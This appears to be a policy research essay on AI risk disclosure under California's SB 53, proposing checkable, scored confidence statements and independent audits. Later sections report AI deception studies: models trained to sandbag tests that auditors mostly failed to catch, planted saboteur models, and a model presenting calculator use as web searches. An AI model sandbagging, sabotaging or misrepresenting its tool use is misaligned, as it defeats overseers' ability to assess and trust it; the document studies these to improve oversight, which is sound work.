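A comment on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The ban also gives companies that do talk about it a reason to be vague. Suppose a company's researchers' estimates of a risk range from 0.05% to 2%. Some of those estimates would contradict a published claim of "below 0.1%", but perhaps none would contradict "very low".

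Some evidence for this effect comes from securities law. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) studied 827 class actions over companies' disclosures and found that companies tended to give investors less information after being sued. But such lawsuits can cost far more than SB 53's maximum penalty, and companies can stop making voluntary forecasts more easily than they can stop publishing a compulsory report.

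The two accusations against OpenAI also support the objection. The company could answer the February accusation by pointing to ambiguous wording, but it was exposed to the September one because it had promised a definite tier for every model. Another company's lawyers might well conclude that it should promise less. SB 53 would make such a change visible, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company whose framework was vague from the start would have no such change to disclose.

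The usual reply is that a company gains less from vague wording if it also has to disclose its evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 this way: companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. The Supreme Court answered a similar objection in *Omnicare* by saying that a company could avoid liability for omissions if it disclosed the basis for its opinion or made clear how tentative the opinion was. By that standard, the company in the example could safely publish the full range of 0.05% to 2% and explain how its researchers produced it. Publishing "very low" with no explanation would be riskier, because readers would be left to assume a basis that may not exist.

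This reply addresses silence better than it addresses vagueness. A large developer in California must publish something about its risk assessments when it releases a new model, but a summary can be short, and the company can redact trade secrets and security details. Courts in securities cases sometimes dismiss very vague statements as "puffery", meaning no reasonable investor would rely on them. If California's courts treated risk ratings the same way, the vaguest statements would carry the least legal risk. The EU Code leaves less room for vagueness, because a signatory that writes only "very low" must still justify that rating to the AI Office.

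The effect in California will also depend on whether the attorney general can obtain the evidence behind a rating. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A vague rating is unlikely to carry much legal risk for a company that can withhold its internal estimates and test records. If investigators can get those records, the company also risks being challenged over any difference between what it published and what it knew.

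## Writing confidence statements that can be checked

A company that wants outsiders to be able to check its risk ratings has to say in advance what would show that a rating was wrong. Existing proposals cover most of what it would need to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It asks developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion and to predict how the model might improve over the next three to six months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a developer define exactly what it claims and justify how long the claim will stay valid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit findings lapse automatically once a key assumption behind them fails.

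The STREAM checklist has no item for a probability. Adding a probability and the separate grade of evidence that intelligence analysts and climate scientists use gives a statement with six parts: a proposition with a test for its truth, a probability or range, a grade of the evidence, a log of the search, the findings that would change the judgement, and an expiry date.

### One sentence rewritten

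Suppose a company writes, "We are moderately confident that Model M cannot give novices significant help with dangerous biology." The table shows how the company could rewrite that sentence. Model M and all the numbers in the table are invented.

| Part | Rewritten statement (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Proposition and test | An outside laboratory will give 200 novices the internet and Model M without safeguards, and 200 others only the internet. By 1 March it will report whether the share who complete three named tasks is at least twice as high in the first group. |
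| Probability | 10% that it is. Our nine assessors' own estimates run from 4% to 25%. |
| Evidence | Medium. Two earlier trials agree, but both used weaker models. |
| Search | Six testers spent 500 hours trying to get the model to guide a novice through the tasks, with safeguards off and with fine-tuning. The same methods found the ability in 14 of 20 models that we had trained to hide it. |
| What would change the judgement | A score above 60% on our protocol test would raise our probability to at least 25%. |
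| Expiry | 1 June, or sooner if new tools raise the protocol score by 10 points. |

The company has replaced "significant help" with the result of one trial, so the forecast will turn out right or wrong. But the claim is now narrower, and the trial's result could be misleading. In the study by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of novices in the internet group succeeded. If that were the success rate with or without the model, a trial of this size would still show a doubling by chance about 5% of the time. The company's 10% has to allow for such a chance result.

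The rewritten version also shows that "moderately confident" meant 90%, which few readers would have guessed. If the laboratory never runs the trial, nobody can score the forecast, so the company should commit to the trial before publishing the number. A company that can't run a trial for every claim could publish forecasts for ten trials and then run one or two chosen at random.

### The Brier score

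The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The company's 10% forecast would score 0.01 if the trial found no doubling and 0.81 if it found one.

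Forecasters get the best expected score by publishing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but publishes p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Publishing a lower number to reassure the public makes the expected score worse.

Scorers average the results of many forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a small real example. In a survey of 421 people, the median respondent estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk levels for its models during 2025:

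| Risk level | Forecast | Raised? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Category removed | – |

The average of the three scores is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone by, and the respondents did much better on some other questions. Questions like these can also become impossible to score, as the one in the last row did when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework.

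### Why "very low" risk is so hard to score

Suppose one company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. If a year passes without a catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0. Such a year is 1.009 times as probable under the first estimate as under the second, so it would take about 254 of them for the evidence to favour the first estimate by ten to one.

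Even if the catastrophe happens, the two companies' Brier scores are close, at 0.998 and 0.980. Their logarithmic scores would be further apart, at 6.9 and 4.6. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a company gave to what happened. But no scoring rule makes up for a lack of events, and collecting more would require more catastrophes.

A company can forecast related events that happen often enough to score. The scores show whether its assessors understand their models and tests, but it is much less certain that they also show whether a 0.1% estimate is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by the time of the analysis. Accuracy on those 38 had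 almost no correlation with participants' views on existential risk by 2100, so it gave little guidance about whose long-term estimates to believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point, that people may be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions but not on long, vague ones.

### Forecasting test results

The easiest forecasts to collect are predictions of a model's test scores, made before anyone runs the tests. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts were almost exactly right for a set of research engineering tasks (1.1 against an actual 1.13) and for very hard mathematics problems (40% against 40.7%). The largest miss was on Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks and the one of the five benchmarks most directly tied to a dangerous ability. Respondents expected 62%, and the best model reached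 82%.

Biosecurity experts made a bigger mistake of the same kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports when 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had also estimated that this ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. A policymaker relying on the experts' dates would have kept using the 0.3% estimate for years too long.

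AI models can make such forecasts too. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 proposed changes would affect the scores of machine-learning systems. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change 82% of the time, and its predictions shared about half their variance with the results. But all five models underestimated large changes. When a score improved by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted about 1.2. The study covered ordinary machine-learning tasks, not safety tests, but a safety team that used these forecasts to decide which dangerous-capability tests to run could miss the large changes it most needs to find. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that language models gave useful signals about which benchmarks would be harder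 but struggled to predict exact scores.

### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

A company can also forecast how often a model will misbehave once the public uses it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this for GPT-5.4. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then measured how often the replacements showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. Those rates were the forecast, which the researchers checked after release by applying the same grader to real conversations.

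They had registered three hypotheses in advance. One was that their method would beat OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. The result supported this (p = 0.047), and the new method was more accurate in six of the nine categories they could compare. Another was that their method would beat assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The result did not support this (p = 0.66), although the method was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories.

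The method beat the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, and did worse in 6 of the other 9. The result for large changes is encouraging, because those are the changes a company most wants warning of. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer cannot rely only on the good forecasts.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports predictions that were off by a median factor of 1.5 across several releases, most of them analysed in retrospect. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the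 simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered. Williams and colleagues explain that they updated their method after the model's release, then froze the predictions before looking at the real data. Freezing them protects against fitting the forecast to the data, but a forecast published before release would have been stronger because it could have informed the decision to release the model.

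The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It would miss behaviour that occurs once in a million messages, which is still about 1,000 times in a billion. It can test OpenAI's claims about everyday misbehaviour, but not its claims about rare catastrophes. Outsiders can run a less accurate version without OpenAI's private data. Using public conversations instead of recent OpenAI ones raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

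### Forecasting what outside testers will find

Forecasts about an independent study are harder to manipulate, because the company does not control the result. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was well suited to such forecasts because the researchers registered it in advance, fixed their statistical plan before learning who had used AI, and had independent judges decide who had completed the tasks.

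Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were in. The table compares their median forecasts with the actual shares of novices who completed the three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
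| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups are uncertain. Biosecurity experts fell in between. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would match specialists on the virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. A company that used either forecast in place of the other would have been badly misled.

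Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the result would affect their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once forecasters learned the outcome. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. This conditional forecast is a numerical version of the fifth part of the template. If a repeat finds those rates, readers can check whether the forecasters raise their estimates as they said they would.

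Results from other fields suggest that a self-assessed confidence label adds little here. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined forecasts of the results of 100 research projects in *Forecasting Social Science*. People overestimated effects, but their average forecast was quite informative. Those who were more confident were less accurate. If the same is true of AI companies' assessors, "we are highly confident" could be a reason for slightly more doubt, and a record of their past scores would be a much better guide to their accuracy.

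### Forecasting safeguards and future ratings

In the biosecurity survey, the median expert put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. Nobody can score these estimates directly, for the same reason they can't score a risk described as "very low".

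Forecasts of how long a safeguard will resist attack are easier to score. A company could forecast a 50% chance that a skilled team will find a critical jailbreak within 500 hours of work. If the chance of success is the same each hour until the team succeeds, it has a 13% chance of succeeding within the first 100 hours. The chance that three independent teams would all succeed that quickly is only about 0.2%, so if they did, the forecast was almost certainly too optimistic. The company would have to specify the attackers' skill, access and reward, since a safeguard that nobody seriously attacks can last indefinitely. Even a good record would show only how much effort an attack takes, not how many people will make that effort or what they would do afterwards.

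A company can test its risk estimate by forecasting how that estimate will change, because a rational estimate today must equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later. Suppose a company puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of next year at 0.1%. It can then expect at most a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes 0.1% to the average. If the company published twenty such estimates and later had to raise five of them tenfold, its original figures were probably too low. If the estimates were sound and independent, five or more such increases would happen at most about 4% of the time.

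This check doesn't require a catastrophe, but it works only if the later estimate covers the same models and the same period, so a higher rating for a more capable successor doesn't count. Anthropic's August 2026 correction of its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons qualifies, and six months was long enough for the fault to emerge. A company that re-rates itself can protect its record by never admitting a mistake, so outside reviewers should do the second rating.

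### Measuring whether evaluators find what is there

Evaluators can measure how often their searches succeed by planting an ability or flaw in some models, then asking colleagues to find it without telling them which models have it.

In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests. A second team, given 160 person-hours, classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the one it had missed but still classified only two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

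Anthropic's own audit did better on an easier problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated tool correctly classified all five within two hours, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each harmless model a probability below 50%. The tool alone caught one of the three saboteurs. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the test provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that hides.

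Both exercises are too small to give a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues say of theirs. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. Larger samples reduce this uncertainty slowly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated auditor found seven of ten planted behaviours, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. If a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a similar flaw, and this auditor finds nothing, that chance should fall to about 14% if the true rate is 35%, or 2% if it is 93%.

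By the rule of three, showing that a method finds at least 90% of planted flaws would require testing it on about 30 flawed models without a miss. The first phase of Taylor and colleagues' exercise took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, testing 30 flawed and 30 honest models would take 1,920 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A leading AI company could spare that much staff time, and it could reuse the result for later models as long as the method and the kind of flaw stayed similar.

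Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trying to fool auditors may produce models that are harder to catch than models that underperform by accident, but that the particular way the flaw was planted may make it easier to undo by training. A company that reports a detection rate should therefore say which flaws it planted.

### Reporting standards and pre-registration

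McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Besides the findings that would overturn a conclusion, they want developers to report how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how much time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them. Developers get full credit for describing this work in detail, for instance in person-hours. STREAM scores measure the quality of the reporting, not of the tests, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test. Readers could still use that account to see that the test was poor.

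To get full credit, a developer must also say whether it registered its interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a fictional company that raises its risk level if a model meets three of five conditions, one of which is that AI increases novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, that would have meant a rise from 6.6% to 36.6%, more than five times as many successes. Registration stops a company from changing the threshold after seeing the results, but someone still has to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

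The OpenAI forecasts show the benefit of registration. Williams and colleagues had registered the comparison with "no change", so readers know that it failed and can treat the more favourable results for large changes as a later finding. Without registration, a company could have published only the results for large changes.

### Independent audits

Someone outside the company has to check that the log, the scores and the registered thresholds are accurate. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for such audits. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access to private information and covers the whole company, including models used only internally. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top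 two levels are not yet feasible. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

An assurance level would fit well beside the grade of evidence in the template, since it shows how much the auditor had to take on trust. It is not a safety rating, because a thorough audit could still find a company's models dangerous.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would also require them to disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions, which would rule out the veto that Anthropic held over METR's 2026 reviews. There is still little evidence that audits would work. METR's reviews and the review of DeepMind's case both found serious gaps in companies' arguments, but nobody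 has shown that audited companies make better release decisions.

### False precision, gaming, secrecy and cost

Many researchers object that a number implies knowledge nobody has. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) raises this objection to forecasts of AI progress, where the date may be far more precise than the definition of the event being forecast. The objection is right about a bare "0.3%", because in the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasts for a large outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Publishing that range shows how much the forecasters disagreed and is still more informative than "low".

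Companies could also game the scores by forecasting things that are almost certain. Suppose a company makes nine safe forecasts at 99%, all correct, and gives 10% to a dangerous result that then occurs. Its average Brier score is 0.08, which looks excellent. The remedy is to compare it with a simple rival:

skill = 1 − (company's score / rival's score)

If a rival made the same nine easy forecasts and gave the dangerous result 30%, its average would be 0.05 and the company's skill would be about −0.65, meaning the company did worse than the rival. Always forecasting "no change" is a good rival when events are common, and individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it, but it is a poor rival for rare dangers because it looks right until the danger arrives. Outsiders should therefore choose at least some questions, including ones where they expect a change.

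Some details could help an attacker, such as the prompts that defeated a safeguard or the steps of a biological test. McCaslin and colleagues would let a company leave these out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing redacted reports and giving full versions to boards and, in some cases, regulators. Under either arrangement, a company could still publish the probability, the expiry date and the number of hours spent, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

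Time is a better reason for doing less. An outside review or a laboratory trial can take months, while companies now release new models every few weeks. But the template's definition, individual estimates and expiry date take only an afternoon to write down, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page form for much of the rest. A company could do that for every rating and save trials, planted flaws and full audits for the judgements that decide whether it releases a model or leaves out a safeguard.
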